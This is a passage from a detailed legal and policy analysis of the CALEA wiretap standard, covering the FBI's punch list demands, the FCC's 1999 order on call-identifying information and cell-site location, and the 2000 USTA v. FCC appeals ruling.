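Formally, the process was more open than this. Wheeler said that the meetings were open, that privacy advocates could vote in the spring ballot and that the committee had considered the views of the Center for Democracy and Technology. The center had spoken out against continuous tracking in 1996 and promised to "intervene again" in the standards process if necessary.

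Privacy groups were allowed to attend the meetings, but they had difficulty influencing the standard. Following the work properly required a week of travel each month and enough engineering knowledge to argue over a document of more than 170 pages. The groups could not get the ESI from the FBI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology learned about the tracking proposal from documents it obtained from a meeting between the bureau and the industry. In August 1997, the Center and the EFF asked the FCC to remove the location and packet provisions from the draft. The industry approved the standard that fall with both provisions still in it, in a vote that excluded privacy groups and the police.

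The complaint therefore seems largely justified, though "closed" is an exaggeration. Privacy groups could embarrass the FBI over its most aggressive request, but the compromise that followed was between the police and the companies. The committee did not need the agreement of anyone who had privacy as a main concern.

### Who controlled the standard

The FBI had considerable influence over the standard and could delay it and win concessions, but it could not dictate the text. Flanigan said that the vast majority of the meetings dealt with law enforcement's concerns, and the industry conceded several features that many of its own members thought unnecessary. But the bureau failed to get any of its punch list into the standard despite more than two years of effort, which does not quite support Dempsey's statement to Congress that the FBI had "dominated" the process.

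The outcome depended largely on who was allowed to vote. The police could defeat the draft in a public ballot, and the companies could pass it among themselves. Neither result is much evidence of whether the draft met section 103. Even the unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it appears, because three companies had objected to the location feature in the spring. They must have dropped their objections, accepted the feature despite them to get a settled standard, or not voted.

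The FBI's power to block the standard also depended on the procedure the industry chose. Section 107 allowed a private vote, and TIA could have held one much earlier. The companies presumably waited because they wanted a standard that the FBI would not challenge. The FBI challenged the standard anyway, with less than a year left before the deadline.

In its 1998 comments to the FCC, TIA argued that attacks from both sides showed that the J-Standard was a reasonable interpretation of the law. The argument is weak because the two sides attacked different parts of the standard. The Justice Department and the FBI wanted the punch list but defended the location and packet provisions, while the privacy groups opposed all of these. Both sides would have raised the same objections if carriers had simply resisted the expensive features and accepted the cheap ones.

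## The FBI's nine added demands and the FCC's 1999 order

### The petitions of 1998

Federal officials and the telephone industry met again on March 6, 1998, three months after the J-Standard came out. The FBI offered to extend the October compliance deadline by 60 days if the industry added the nine punch list items, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC Is Drawn Into CALEA Fray*. This was a small concession, since the equipment took about two years to build. Wheeler, speaking for the cellular companies, said the bureau had made it clear that it would go to the FCC if the industry refused.

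Three petitions then reached the FCC in about a week:

- On March 26, the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that the J-Standard was too broad because it covered location and whole data packets. It also said that CALEA did not require any of the punch list, and asked the FCC to delay the law indefinitely while a narrower standard was developed.
- On March 27, the Justice Department and the FBI argued that the standard was too narrow without the punch list. They wanted carriers to have 18 months to comply after the FCC's decision.
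- On April 2, TIA asked the FCC to settle the dispute, suspend enforcement in the meantime, allow at least 24 months for compliance, and leave any redrafting to its own subcommittee.

The Department of Justice gave the public three examples of what police would miss. A prisoner could talk to criminal associates on a conference call his girlfriend had set up, and police could not listen after she hung up. A suspect could switch between two calls without police knowing whom he was talking to. A suspect could also hide the number he was calling by going through a calling card service's 800 number. These examples illustrate about four of the nine items.

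Gregson reported that a senior Justice official told the trade press, "This is not about technology; it's about the funding." Much of the industry's opposition was about funding, but the privacy groups would have objected to the features even if they had cost nothing.

The two agencies wanted the FCC to start from their proposed rule instead of the industry's text, according to RCR Wireless' *Neither Side Changes Stance on CALEA*. They also told the FCC that the industry's first working draft had contained all nine items. If so, some engineers had considered including them, but an early draft is poor evidence of what Congress required.

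The FCC built on the J-Standard and examined eleven disputed features one by one. Privacy groups wanted two of them removed, and the FBI wanted the other nine added. The FCC published tentative conclusions in November 1998 and its decision, the *Third Report and Order*, in August 1999.

### The nine items and the rulings

The cost figures in this table are the revenue that five manufacturers expected from selling each feature to carriers.

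| Item | What police would get | Estimate | FCC's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference-call content | Everything said on a conference call the suspect set up, even while he is on hold or after he leaves | $37 million | Required, but not after he hangs up |
| Party hold, join and drop | A message whenever someone goes on hold, joins or leaves | $64 million | Required if the network produces a signal |
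| Subject-initiated signaling | A message when the suspect uses a feature such as call forwarding or three-way calling | $35 million | Required if the network produces a signal |
| Network signaling | A message when the network sends the suspect a ring, busy tone, message light or similar signal | $57 million | Required for some signals |
| Timing information | Prompt delivery of call-identifying information, with an accurate time on each message | $20 million | Required, with looser limits |
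| Surveillance status | Regular confirmation that the tap is working on the right line | $37 million | Rejected |
| Continuity check tone | A tone showing that the line from the carrier to the police is working | $3 million | Rejected |
| Feature status | A message when the suspect's calling features or telephone number change | $40 million | Rejected |
| Dialed digit extraction | Digits the suspect presses after connecting to another carrier | $121 million | Required |

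The six items the FCC required make up $334 million of the $414 million total. The FCC rejected the cheapest item and required the most expensive one because it considered cost only after deciding whether section 103 covered an item. To be covered, an item had to deliver either call content or call-identifying information that was reasonably available to the carrier.

The three rejected items would have given police information about the tap itself. The FBI argued from the words "shall ensure" in section 103 that a carrier cannot ensure its network is capable of a tap without checking that the tap works. Police had been able to check this themselves on analog lines. The FCC replied that the Act requires the capability but not continual proof of it. Carriers could offer the features voluntarily or for payment. AT&T pointed out that police could already learn about changes to a suspect's service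 with a subpoena.

This reading of the text is sensible, but it does not fully solve the problem. If a tap fails without anyone noticing, police cannot go back and record the conversations they missed. The FCC said only that it was confident carriers and police would work together.

The FBI also wanted to limit the number of formats in which carriers could deliver information, so that police would not need equipment for dozens of them. The FCC refused this too. An assistant attorney general had conceded in February 1998 that CALEA did not mandate a single delivery interface.

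### A three-way call

Suppose police have a Title III order for Adams, whose line has call waiting and three-way calling. The FCC's 1998 notice and 1999 order describe the messages in enough detail to follow one call.

| What happens | Under the J-Standard | What the punch list would add |
|---|---|---|
| Adams calls Baker | The number Adams dialed | A message that Adams heard ringing or a busy tone |
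| Clark calls Adams while they are talking | Clark's number | A message that Adams heard the call-waiting tone |
| Adams puts Baker on hold and answers Clark | No message about the hold | Messages that Adams used the feature and that Baker is on hold |
| Adams joins all three together | A message that the calls have merged, if the switch treats them as separate calls | A message that Baker has rejoined |
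| Adams puts the others on hold and they keep talking | None of their conversation | Their conversation and a hold message |
| Adams hangs up and the others keep talking | No message until the whole call ends | A message that Adams has left and, as the FBI proposed it, the rest of the conversation |

The timing item would also put an accurate time on each message.

TIA said the J-Standard already covered most of what police needed to know about people joining and leaving calls, so only the hold messages were new. The FBI answered that the existing messages tracked calls instead of people. If a manufacturer's switch treated several connections as one call, police would get no message when someone joined, and the standard did not require a message when one person left. The information police received would therefore have depended partly on who made the switch.

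The two sides also disagreed about whether the messages would be useful as evidence. The FBI wanted to use them to show who had heard what. AT&T said it had reviewed all the wiretapping cases and found no decision in which this was an issue. TIA added that a person can put the receiver down and walk away, so the only persuasive evidence that someone heard a statement is that he responded to it. This is a fair criticism of the join messages, but a hold message could still show that someone had not heard a statement.

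PrimeCo, a wireless carrier, pointed out that police with a Title III order could already hear ringing and busy tones on the line. Separate messages reporting those tones would make more difference under a pen register order, when police are not supposed to listen. The Center for Democracy and Technology accused the FBI of trying to move more data into the category available with a pen register order, which police could get under a lower legal standard.

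The FCC sided with the FBI on the messages that report when someone joins a call, is put on hold, or leaves. It reasoned that a join message appears to identify the call's origin, a drop message its termination, and a hold message its "temporary origin, temporary termination, or re-direction". The industry had read these terms as telephone numbers, and Bell Atlantic argued that they referred to places in the network, not moments in time. "Temporary termination" looks strained as a reading of the statute, and the appeals court later found that the FCC had not explained its interpretation properly.

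The FCC limited the messages to signals that the network produces. Many telephones have a hold button that sends nothing to the switch, so a carrier does not have to report its use. TIA had warned that hundreds of features in a modern switch send signals of some kind. The FCC also excluded signals that carriers use only to supervise their networks and that the customer never sees or hears.

### When police can listen to a conference call

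Section 103 covers communications "to or from equipment, facilities, or services of a subscriber". The FBI argued that the subscriber pays for the conference service, so the other people on the call are using the subscriber's services even when the subscriber is not on the call. TIA replied that wiretap law had always tied a tap to the subscriber's own line. It argued that police had shown probable cause for that line, and that listening to people no longer connected to it could violate the Fourth Amendment.

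The FCC based its answer on whether the suspect still has a circuit connected to the call:

1. While Adams is taking part, the carrier must deliver the whole conversation.
2. While Adams has the others on hold, it must deliver what they say to each other, because the network keeps his circuit open so that he can rejoin.
3. Once Adams hangs up, it does not have to deliver the rest. The FCC concluded that the conversation no longer runs to or from his equipment, facilities or services. It added that delivering it would not be cost-effective and might expose private communications.
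4. If Clark takes a separate call from Davis during the conference, the carrier does not have to deliver that call.
5. Some conference services have participants dial into a shared connection, known as a bridge, which may belong to another carrier. To keep listening there, police need a Title III order that covers the bridge, and the company running it should give them an access point.

This applies only if the carrier's system lets the others keep talking after the suspect leaves the call. Carriers do not have to redesign a service that disconnects everyone at that point.

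In 1998 the FCC had proposed a broader rule, under which carriers would have had to keep delivering a call after the subscriber hung up if it still ran through the subscriber's equipment, facilities or services. Under the final rule, the Justice Department did not get what it wanted in its first example, because the prisoner's girlfriend can end the surveillance by hanging up, though police can keep listening if she puts the call on hold.

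The rule is clear enough for engineers to apply, and it keeps the tap connected to the line for which police have an order, but it is easy to evade. AirTouch had similarly argued that a suspect could evade the FBI's original proposal by having someone else set up the call or by using another company's conference service.

### The compromise on timing

The J-Standard required "expeditious access" to call-identifying information but set no time limit. The FBI had originally asked for delivery within half a second. By 1999 it wanted each message delivered within 3 seconds 99 percent of the time, with a time stamp accurate to 100 milliseconds. It said that in a kidnapping, for example, a number that arrives after the call ends may be of little use. SBC, a local telephone company, replied that the FBI could not name a case in which faster delivery would have prevented a crime.

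TIA denied that CALEA required any of this but was willing to accept a reasonable limit. It proposed a limit of 8 seconds, to be met 95 percent of the time, with an accuracy of about 200 milliseconds.

The two sides also measured the delay from different points. The FBI measured it from when the information reached the intercept access point, while TIA measured it from when the equipment that forwards messages to the police later detected the information. Some messages might not reach that equipment until well after the event, so under TIA's version a carrier could have met the 8-second limit while the police waited much longer.

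The FCC's timing rule used the FBI's starting point and TIA's numbers. When someone answered a call, for example, the message had to arrive within eight seconds after the signal reached the access point. Carriers had to meet this limit for at least 95 percent of messages, and time stamps had to be accurate to within a fifth of a second. Sprint PCS said it already delivered various types of information within 4 to 6 seconds, so some carriers probably did not find the limit very demanding.

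The FCC gave two legal reasons for requiring time stamps. The first, that a time stamp is itself call-identifying information, is doubtful because the time of a call does not show where the call came from or went. The second, stronger reason rests on Section 103, which requires carriers to deliver call-identifying information in a way that lets police match it to the right communication. Accurate times help police do this when several calls happen close together.

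### Three meanings of "reasonably available"

The FCC also had to decide when call-identifying information is "reasonably available". There were three definitions:

- **The industry's:** the information is present at an intercept access point "for call processing purposes", meaning that the switch there uses it to handle the call.
- **The FBI's:** the information is present in any part of the network that lets the customer make, receive or direct calls, and the carrier can get at it there, or send it to an access point elsewhere, without unreasonably affecting the network's ability to process calls.
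- **The FCC's:** the information is present at an intercept access point, and the carrier can make it available "without the carrier being unduly burdened with network modifications".

Suppose a busy tone comes from a distant switch and passes through the suspect's local switch, where the carrier has its access point. The tone is not reasonably available under the industry's definition because the local switch does not use it. It is reasonably available under the FCC's definition if the carrier can report it without too much work. Only the FBI's definition could cover a signal in a distant part of the carrier's network that never passes the access point.

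The FBI objected that the industry's definition let carriers put access points anywhere, including places with little information. The cellular companies' association replied that a carrier that did this would violate the standard. The FCC's definition leaves part of the FBI's concern unresolved, because information must still be present at an access point.

The FBI also argued that availability was a purely technical question and had nothing to do with "carrier balance sheets". Most of the industry wanted the FCC to consider cost, and the FCC agreed that it could consider both cost and privacy. It did not say how large a burden had to be to be undue. In 1994, the House Judiciary Committee had written that carriers need not modify their systems to make information available. The FCC's definition expects them to make some modifications, so it seems to go further than the committee intended.

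### Digits dialed after the call connects

The new definition mattered most for post-cut-through digits. Suppose a drug distributor dials an 800 number to reach a long-distance company and then enters his supplier's number. His local carrier needs only the 800 number to route the call. The later digits pass through its switch as tones on the same channel as his voice. Police who served a pen register order on the local carrier would learn which long-distance company he used but not whom he called.

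The FBI wanted the local carrier to detect these tones and send police the digits. TIA said carriers could not separate telephone numbers from other digits, such as credit card numbers. The FBI agreed that automatic separation would be ideal, but said carriers should deliver all the digits until they could do it.

Companies suggested three other ways for police to get the numbers. The FCC rejected each of them:

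1. Police could get a Title III order and listen to the tones themselves. The FCC objected that this would require probable cause for information that Congress had made available under a pen register order.
2. Police could serve a pen register order on the long-distance company. The FCC thought this could take too long, especially if a caller went through several companies, and that it might not save the public any money.
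3. Police could use a pen register order to receive the whole audio channel and extract the digits with their own equipment. The FCC objected that they would then be receiving the conversation as well.

The FBI said the third method could cost police up to $20 million a year. It added, with some justification, that officers might overhear innocent conversations.

The FCC therefore required local carriers to extract the digits. It found that the digits were present at the access point and that carriers could deliver them without undue burden. It gave little explanation for the second finding, even though digit extraction was the most expensive item on the list. AirTouch cited a vendor's estimate of about $1,000 for each extraction. At that rate, a switch able to handle 200 taps at once would cost an extra $200,000, roughly as much as the software for the whole punch list.

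The FCC's privacy reasoning has a similar gap. It rejected the third alternative because it would expose content under a pen register order, but the FCC's own rule would also expose content whenever a suspect entered a bank account number. An account number is less revealing than a whole conversation, so the FCC's rule was still less intrusive. The second alternative would have avoided most of the problem, since the long-distance company uses the digits to route the call and can more easily tell which ones are a telephone number. The FCC admitted it was concerned about both cost and privacy, and told police to limit their search to call-identifying digits.

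### What the features would cost

When the FCC made its first proposals in November 1998, it had few usable cost figures. Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth complained that it did "little good" to hear that a feature would be "difficult" or "expensive", and asked for numbers. AirTouch had made one of the few specific claims, saying a vendor expected the punch list to take 160 percent more effort than the J-Standard.

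Five manufacturers then estimated their revenue at $916 million from the core J-Standard and $414 million from the punch list. By these estimates, the punch list would cost less than half as much as the standard, which is hard to reconcile with AirTouch's claim.

The industry said the true cost was much higher. The cellular companies' association estimated that the core standard alone would cost all carriers more than $4 billion. GTE expected to spend over $400 million on its landline network, though the manufacturers expected only $569 million in landline revenue from all their customers. The estimates differed partly because the $916 million was only what five manufacturers expected to earn from software and some hardware. Carriers would also have to pay other suppliers and their own engineers, and GTE said many of its switches came from manufacturers outside the five.

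The FBI thought the estimates were too high, and irrelevant to the FCC's task in any case. It told the FCC that:

- the figures used list prices, although manufacturers gave discounts of up to 65 percent;
- the government would reimburse a substantial part of the cost, because many switches dated from before 1995;
- some of the revenue might relate to the separate rules on simultaneous taps;
- the manufacturers might have counted small remote switches that did not need their own software;
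- even the industry's worst case would add very little to the average monthly bill if carriers spread it over five years.

The landline companies' association replied that there was no evidence of such discounts and that the FBI interpreted the reimbursement rules so narrowly that carriers would recover little. A full 65 percent discount would have cut the punch list's cost to about $145 million.

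SBC put its landline costs at $326 million for the J-Standard alone and $340 million with the punch list. The punch list would therefore have added only about $14 million, a much smaller share of the total than the manufacturers' estimates implied.

The FCC accepted the manufacturers' totals as "a reasonable guide" but acknowledged that they left out some of the carriers' costs. It compared the cost of each item with that of the core standard, which carriers had already agreed to provide. Ameritech wanted the FCC to exclude any item that cost more than 5 percent of the core standard's cost, which would have ruled out dialed digit extraction, the party messages and network signaling. The FCC called this cutoff arbitrary. For each of the six items it required, it found that the cost was not "so exorbitant as to require automatic exclusion".

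This test was very easy to pass because only an extreme cost would fail it. The comparison also made every addition look cheaper if the original standard was expensive. Carriers had agreed to the core standard because the law required them to have one, so their agreement does not show that they thought it was good value.

Bell Atlantic Mobile asked the FCC to decide for the whole industry whether carriers should have to pay for modifying equipment installed after January 1, 1995. The FCC said the Act allowed it to decide this only for individual carriers that petitioned.

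### Cell-tower location

The FCC kept both features that the privacy groups wanted removed. For the location feature, it required wireless carriers to identify the cell site (the tower or antenna handling the call) at the start and end of each call.

The Center for Democracy and Technology argued that "origin" and "destination" do not refer to physical locations. The other privacy groups pointed out that the J-Standard itself defined these words without mentioning physical location. They also quoted the House Judiciary Committee, which had written that carriers must identify the numbers involved in a call "but not the physical location of targets". US West, a telephone company, agreed that the law required only numbers.

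The FBI relied on the exception in section 103 for pen register orders, under which call-identifying information may not reveal a suspect's location. It reasoned that Congress would hardly have needed this exception if call-identifying information never included location. The FCC agreed. It concluded that police need some authority beyond a pen register order to get location, but did not say exactly what authority. It also compared the feature with landline service, where police could usually work out a caller's address from the telephone number.

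The argument from the exception is reasonable, but Congress may have added the exception only as a precaution, and the committee's statement supports the opposite conclusion. The FCC's argument from the industry's agreement was weaker. That agreement showed that carriers could provide location, but it was a concession to the FBI and was not evidence of what the law required.

New York City's police wanted more precise locations, which carriers could calculate from several towers. The FCC refused because of the risk to privacy. Under the rule, police could still learn roughly where someone was each time that person made or received a call, but a phone that is switched on and not in use reports nothing. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2009) therefore overstated the decision when it described the FCC as having approved a proposal to turn wireless phones into "tracking devices".

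### Whole data packets

The packet decision was harder to defend. In 1998 the FCC had written that CALEA's privacy requirement "would seem to be violated" if carriers gave police whole packets under a pen register order, as the J-Standard allowed. In 1999 it again found significant privacy problems but still required carriers to deliver packet communications under the J-Standard by September 30, 2001.

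The FCC said it did not yet know enough to write a better rule. Some packet systems, unlike Internet systems, set up a connection first, much like a telephone call, and the carrier receives the address before any content. The FCC worried that a single rule for all packet systems could hold back new technology. It asked TIA to study the problem and report a permanent solution by September 30, 2000.

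Until then, the FCC relied on the law barring police who had only a pen register order from using the content in court. The FCC acknowledged that this protected privacy only "to a certain extent". An officer could still read a message and act on what it said.

The FBI argued more persuasively that police with a pen register on an analog line had always had access to the whole line, including the voices, and that the law had relied on them not to listen. It also said that police equipment could easily separate a packet's address from its content. The Center for Democracy and Technology replied that if separation was so easy, carriers should do it before handing anything over. US West said that carriers could not, because the addresses sit in several layers of the data. The FCC did not settle who was right, and its interim rule left customers with the privacy risk while TIA looked for a solution.

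### The parts nobody reviewed

The FCC examined only the eleven disputed features and the definition of "reasonably available", which its own proposals had raised. EPIC, the EFF and the ACLU objected that the FCC was shielding the industry's standard from public scrutiny by refusing to hear comments on anything else. They said this undermined the FCC's authority over the process and was inconsistent with the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules.

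The FCC replied that section 107 required it to resolve specific disputes raised in petitions. In April 1998 it had invited comments on what CALEA required, and nobody had identified any other deficiency. It also noted that all interested participants had been able to vote on a draft in the spring of 1997.

The reply is mostly convincing. EPIC, EFF and the ACLU wanted the whole standard rejected, but their specific objections in 1998 concerned location, packets and the punch list. If they knew of another feature that violated CALEA, they could have named it then.

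The reference to the 1997 ballot is less persuasive, because privacy groups could not vote on the version the industry finally approved. The FCC also assumed that critics would find any serious flaw in a long technical document, though few people outside the industry and the FBI had the expertise to look for one.

The FCC applied the same principle to paging, satellite and other mobile radio systems. It said its rulings were not necessarily appropriate for them, and that it had no power to set standards for them without a petition. New York City's police had asked paging companies for more than the paging industry's standard provided, but nobody had challenged the standard, so the FCC did not change it.

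### Back to the committee

The FCC sent the J-Standard back to TIA's subcommittee TR45.2 with instructions to add the six items, rather than writing the new specifications itself. The Justice Department and the FBI had opposed this because they expected further delay. The FCC had said in 1998 that doing the work itself would probably take longer, since it would have to rely heavily on the subcommittee's engineers anyway.

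TIA wanted FCC staff to take part in the drafting and encouraged privacy groups and police to join. The FCC said its staff would monitor the work but not participate, so that it could remain impartial if another dispute arose. It also told TIA that another interim standard would be enough, which spared the subcommittee another public ballot under ANSI procedures.

The FCC set four deadlines:

| Date | What was due |
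|---|---|
| March 30, 2000 | TIA's revised standard, including the six items |
| June 30, 2000 | Carriers' compliance with the core J-Standard, including cell-site location |
| September 30, 2000 | TIA's report on packet communications |
| September 30, 2001 | Carriers' delivery of packet communications and the six items |

TIA had said it could have a draft ready for a vote in 180 days, but not an approved standard. The FCC gave it seven months. Several carriers doubted they could meet the June 2000 deadline for the core standard, and BellSouth said only one of its suppliers had promised to meet it. The FCC refused a general extension, though it expected extension requests from carriers in areas with few wiretaps. The FBI was already negotiating with those carriers.

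TIA had asked that the deadline for the six items be three years after June 2000. The Justice Department and the FBI had suggested 18 months after the revised standard was adopted. The FCC set the deadline at September 30, 2001, exactly 18 months after that standard was due.

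## The 2000 court ruling in USTA v. FCC

Carriers and privacy groups challenged the FCC's order in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. The United States Telecom Association (USTA), which represented the landline companies, petitioned jointly with the cellular companies' association and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, EPIC and the ACLU filed another petition. TIA intervened on the same side and concentrated on dialed digit extraction, the most expensive item the FCC had added.

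The challengers attacked six features. Two, cell-tower location and packet-mode delivery, were already in the J-Standard, so the carriers' associations were challenging parts of their own industry's standard. The other four were punch list items: dialed digit extraction, the party hold, join and drop messages, subject-initiated signaling, and network signaling. Nobody contested the FCC's rulings on the other five punch list items.

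On August 15, 2000, Judge Tatel, writing for a three-judge panel, vacated the four punch list requirements and sent them back to the FCC. The court left location and packet-mode delivery in place.

### Whether the Act meant only telephone numbers

At the time, courts reviewed an agency's reading of a statute in two steps that the Supreme Court had set out in *Chevron* (1984). Judges first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question. If it had, they had to follow its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible reading by the agency that administered it, even if they would have read it differently.

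The challengers tried to win at the first step. They argued that "call-identifying information" plainly meant telephone numbers, so carriers did not have to report cell towers, hold signals or busy tones. Tatel gave three reasons for thinking the Act was not that clear:

- Congress used the words "telephone number" elsewhere in CALEA and could have used them in this definition.
- The definition covers "signaling information" as well as dialing information.
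- The exception that keeps location out of pen register cases would be unnecessary, as the FCC had argued, if call-identifying information consisted only of numbers.

The challengers also relied on the House Judiciary Committee's report, which described "call-identifying information" mostly as numbers. Tatel found the report ambiguous too, because it mentioned "signalling messages". This reasoning is weak, since the committee was describing messages that identify the numbers dialed.

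The challengers' best argument came from the older surveillance law, which defined pen registers and trap and trace devices as recording numbers. They said it would make no sense for Congress to require a capability that police had no legal power to use. Tatel replied that CALEA "neither cross references nor incorporates" those definitions. That is not quite right, because CALEA's location exception refers to the older law's definitions of both devices, and Tatel omitted that reference when he quoted the exception. The mistake may not matter much, though. If Congress had the older definitions in front of it and did not use them to define call-identifying information, it may have wanted a broader meaning.

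The J-Standard defined origin, direction, destination and termination as telephone numbers. Tatel considered this irrelevant at the first step because a definition written by engineers could not show what Congress had intended.

Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department claimed that the Act unambiguously required the disputed features, and Tatel saw no sign that Congress had plainly meant to require all of them. The government instead asked the court to defer to the FCC at the second step of the Chevron test.

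### Held calls and busy signals

On the punch list, the court found that the FCC had failed to explain its choices, and it never decided whether to defer to the agency's reading of the statute. Administrative law requires an agency to explain its choices well enough for judges to follow its reasoning, so an agency can lose even if its reading of the statute is permissible.

Tatel listed what the FCC had included under each statutory word. "Origin" covered the number of an incoming call, a tone announcing a second caller, and the return of someone who had been on hold. "Termination" covered the numbers of outgoing calls, hold signals, people dropping out of conference calls, busy signals and ringing. The FCC had not explained how one word could include all of these.

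Suppose Adams calls Baker, puts him on hold for a minute and then comes back. On the FCC's account, the hold may be a "temporary termination" and the return a "temporary origin", although the two telephones are the same and the call has not ended. One defense would be to treat each stretch of conversation as a separate communication. The FBI had made a similar argument, but the FCC never adopted it or explained why it was right.

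The busy signal is harder to fit into the statutory definition. The FCC wrote that ringing and busy signals clearly count because they "indicate information about the termination of a call", but Congress asked for information that *identifies* the termination of a *communication*. When Adams hears a busy tone, police already have the number he dialed. They learn from the tone that he did not get through, so there may have been no communication to terminate.

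Tatel wrote that the FCC had offered "neither analysis nor explanation", which is slightly unfair to the order as a whole. The FCC had said that police needed the party messages to tell who was talking to whom, and that the messages would help them screen out people who were not talking to the suspect. These are sensible reasons for police to want the messages, but they do not show that a hold signal meets the definition.

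### The requirement to identify a deficiency

The court considered the missing explanation especially serious because Congress had given industry the "first crack" at the standard. On Tatel's reading, the FCC could change the standard only after finding it deficient. The FCC had added features that did not fit the J-Standard's definitions of the four key terms, but did not say what was wrong with those definitions. Tatel wrote that allowing this would "weaken the major role Congress obviously expected industry to play".

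The text of section 107 supports this requirement only indirectly. It lets an agency or person petition the FCC if they *believe* a standard is deficient, but it does not expressly require the FCC to find that it is. The court's inference is still reasonable, because a safe harbor would offer little protection if the FCC could replace the industry's standard merely because it preferred another.

The FCC could have met the requirement without much difficulty, as it had elsewhere in the same order. There, it called the industry's definition of "reasonably available" too narrow, explained why, and substituted its own. It needed to do the same for "origin" and "termination".

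According to the FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002), the cellular companies' association argued after the ruling that the agency had to begin by accepting the industry's definitions, which nobody had challenged as deficient. AT&T said that rejecting them would waste engineering knowledge that Congress had wanted to use. Neither argument follows from the opinion. Knowing what signals a switch produces does not make engineers experts on whether Congress wanted police to have them, and the court had said that the industry's definitions were no guide to what Congress intended. It did require the FCC to give reasons for departing from those definitions.

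### How the court handled cost

The FCC had defended each item's cost mainly by calling it "not so exorbitant" next to the price of the core J-Standard. Tatel held this up against the two cost factors in section 107 and objected that the FCC had not said:

- how it measured cost-effectiveness;
- what it would cost to get the same information in another way;
- what would happen to residential telephone bills;
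- why an increase of more than 45 percent over the core standard was not exorbitant.

At the hearing, the judges asked whether 90 percent would have been too much. The FCC's lawyer answered, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise." The court called the FCC's treatment of cost a classic case of arbitrary and capricious action.

The 45 percent figure is misleading. It is the $414 million price of all nine items divided by the $916 million price of the core standard, but the FCC had required only six of the nine, and the challengers were contesting only four. The calculation can be redone using the FCC's list of manufacturers' estimates.

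| Items counted | Price | Share of the core standard's price |
|---|---|---|
| All nine items the FBI wanted | $414 million | 45.2% |
| The six the FCC required | $334 million | 36.5% |
| The four before the court | $277 million | 30.2% |
| The two that nobody challenged | $57 million | 6.2% |

The FCC's order increased the price by about 36 percent. The items the court was reviewing added about 30 percent, so the court's figure was one and a half times what it should have been. The FCC encouraged the mistake by discussing the total for all nine items when it introduced its test.

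The FCC's reasoning fails even with the corrected figure, because the FCC had no way to tell an acceptable increase from an exorbitant one. It could not have justified 30 percent any better than 45. But the corrected figure does make the case against the punch list look less dramatic.

The average also combines very different increases for wireless and landline companies. For wireless companies, the six items added about $187 million to a core price of $348 million, an increase of 54 percent. For landline companies, they added about $147 million to $569 million, or 26 percent. If "residential ratepayers" meant mainly people with a telephone line at home, the customers Congress had singled out faced the smaller increase. The FCC could have made this point from its own table. It also reported the FBI's claim that the effect on monthly bills would be minimal, but made no finding on whether that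 was true.

The FCC could also have attempted a cost-effectiveness comparison. Manufacturers expected to earn $121 million from dialed digit extraction. The FBI said police would spend as much as $20 million a year if they extracted the digits themselves. On these figures, having the carriers do it would pay for itself in about six years.

This comparison is rough. The $121 million leaves out some of the carriers' expenses, and the FBI had an interest in giving a high figure for its own expenses. The FCC had said that the alternatives might not be much cheaper and would shift the cost to police, but it gave no figures. A calculation like this one would at least have given the judges something to review.

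### Private digits

Dialed digit extraction also raised a privacy problem, because the FCC's rules had to protect communications that police had no authority to intercept. Many of the digits people press during a call are private, and Tatel's examples were bank account numbers, voice-mail passwords, messages to pagers and prescription numbers. The FCC had required carriers to be able to hand over all of these, along with any telephone numbers, under a pen register order.

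The government replied that police could lawfully receive all the digits under such an order because another statute required them to use reasonably available technology to avoid processing digits that were content. Tatel noted that no court had considered this argument and that police might need a Title III order. The FCC therefore had to explain how its rule would protect the content digits.

The FCC's lawyer told the judges that the agency had addressed privacy "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". Judge Tatel wrote that neither hand wringing nor worrying could substitute for reasoned decision-making.

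The court also criticized the FCC for rejecting other ways of getting the numbers because they would cost police money or take them more time. Any privacy protection burdens the police to some extent, so a burden cannot be enough to rule one out. This criticism is persuasive for the proposal that police go to the long-distance company, which knows which digits are a telephone number. It is less fair about why the FCC rejected the proposal that police take the whole audio channel and extract the digits themselves. The FCC had objected that police would then also receive the conversation, a privacy reason that the court did not mention. Still, showing that this method would be worse for privacy does not explain how the method the FCC chose protects it.

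### Why cell-tower location survived

The court found the FCC's decision on location "both reasoned and reasonable". The FCC had based its conclusion on the text of the location exception. Its lawyers added in their brief that a mobile phone sends signals to the nearest tower at the start and end of a call, and that these signals are clearly "signaling information".

The court also accepted the FCC's comparison with landline numbers and found that the agency had taken privacy seriously. The FCC had recognized that police would need more than a pen register order, which the Justice Department conceded, and had rejected more precise tracking.

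The weakest part of this reasoning is its treatment of the House Judiciary Committee's statement that carriers would not have to report "the physical location of targets". Tatel accepted the FCC's suggestion that the committee was discussing an earlier version of the bill, before Congress added "direction" and "termination" to the definition. But the FCC had classified a cell tower as the "origin" or "destination" of a call, and by this account those words were already in the earlier version. The additions therefore do not explain why location would have become call-identifying information. The exception for pen register orders is still a good argument, and the court's conclusion probably does not depend on how it explained the committee's statement.

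### Capability and legal authority

The court upheld packet-mode delivery for different reasons. Nobody disputed that a packet's address was call-identifying information, so the ambiguity of that term did not matter. The parties instead disputed the FCC's interim rule, which let carriers hand over whole packets under a pen register order.

Tatel wrote that if the FCC thought the J-Standard expanded what police could lawfully obtain, it was "simply mistaken". Every capability in section 103 depends on police having "a court order or other lawful authorization". Neither the FCC nor the industry could use a technical standard to reduce the evidence police need to obtain a particular kind of information, or to remove the procedural safeguards.

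A carrier may thus have to build a switch that can deliver whole packets, because police with a Title III order are entitled to them. Police with only a pen register order are not entitled to the contents, even if the switch can deliver them. The Justice Department agreed that section 103 does not require a carrier to provide information that police lack the authority to obtain.

The ruling set an important limit on what a standard can do, but it did not solve the engineering problem of separating a packet's address from its message. If carriers could not do this, then under a strict reading of the ruling, police with a pen register order could get nothing from a packet network. The court did not decide whether police could lawfully receive the whole packet and record only the address, as the FBI proposed.

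It is also not obvious why the court accepted legal limits on the police as a safeguard for packets but found them insufficient for dialed digits. In both cases, the carrier might give police private material along with what they were allowed to have, and police were supposed to ignore the private material. The FCC had admitted that both arrangements raised privacy concerns. The main differences were that the FCC had asked TIA to study the packet problem and report within a year, and that it was leaving a provision of the industry's standard in place in the meantime. For dialed digits, the FCC was adding a new requirement and had no plan to fix the privacy problem.

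### The advantage of being in the original standard

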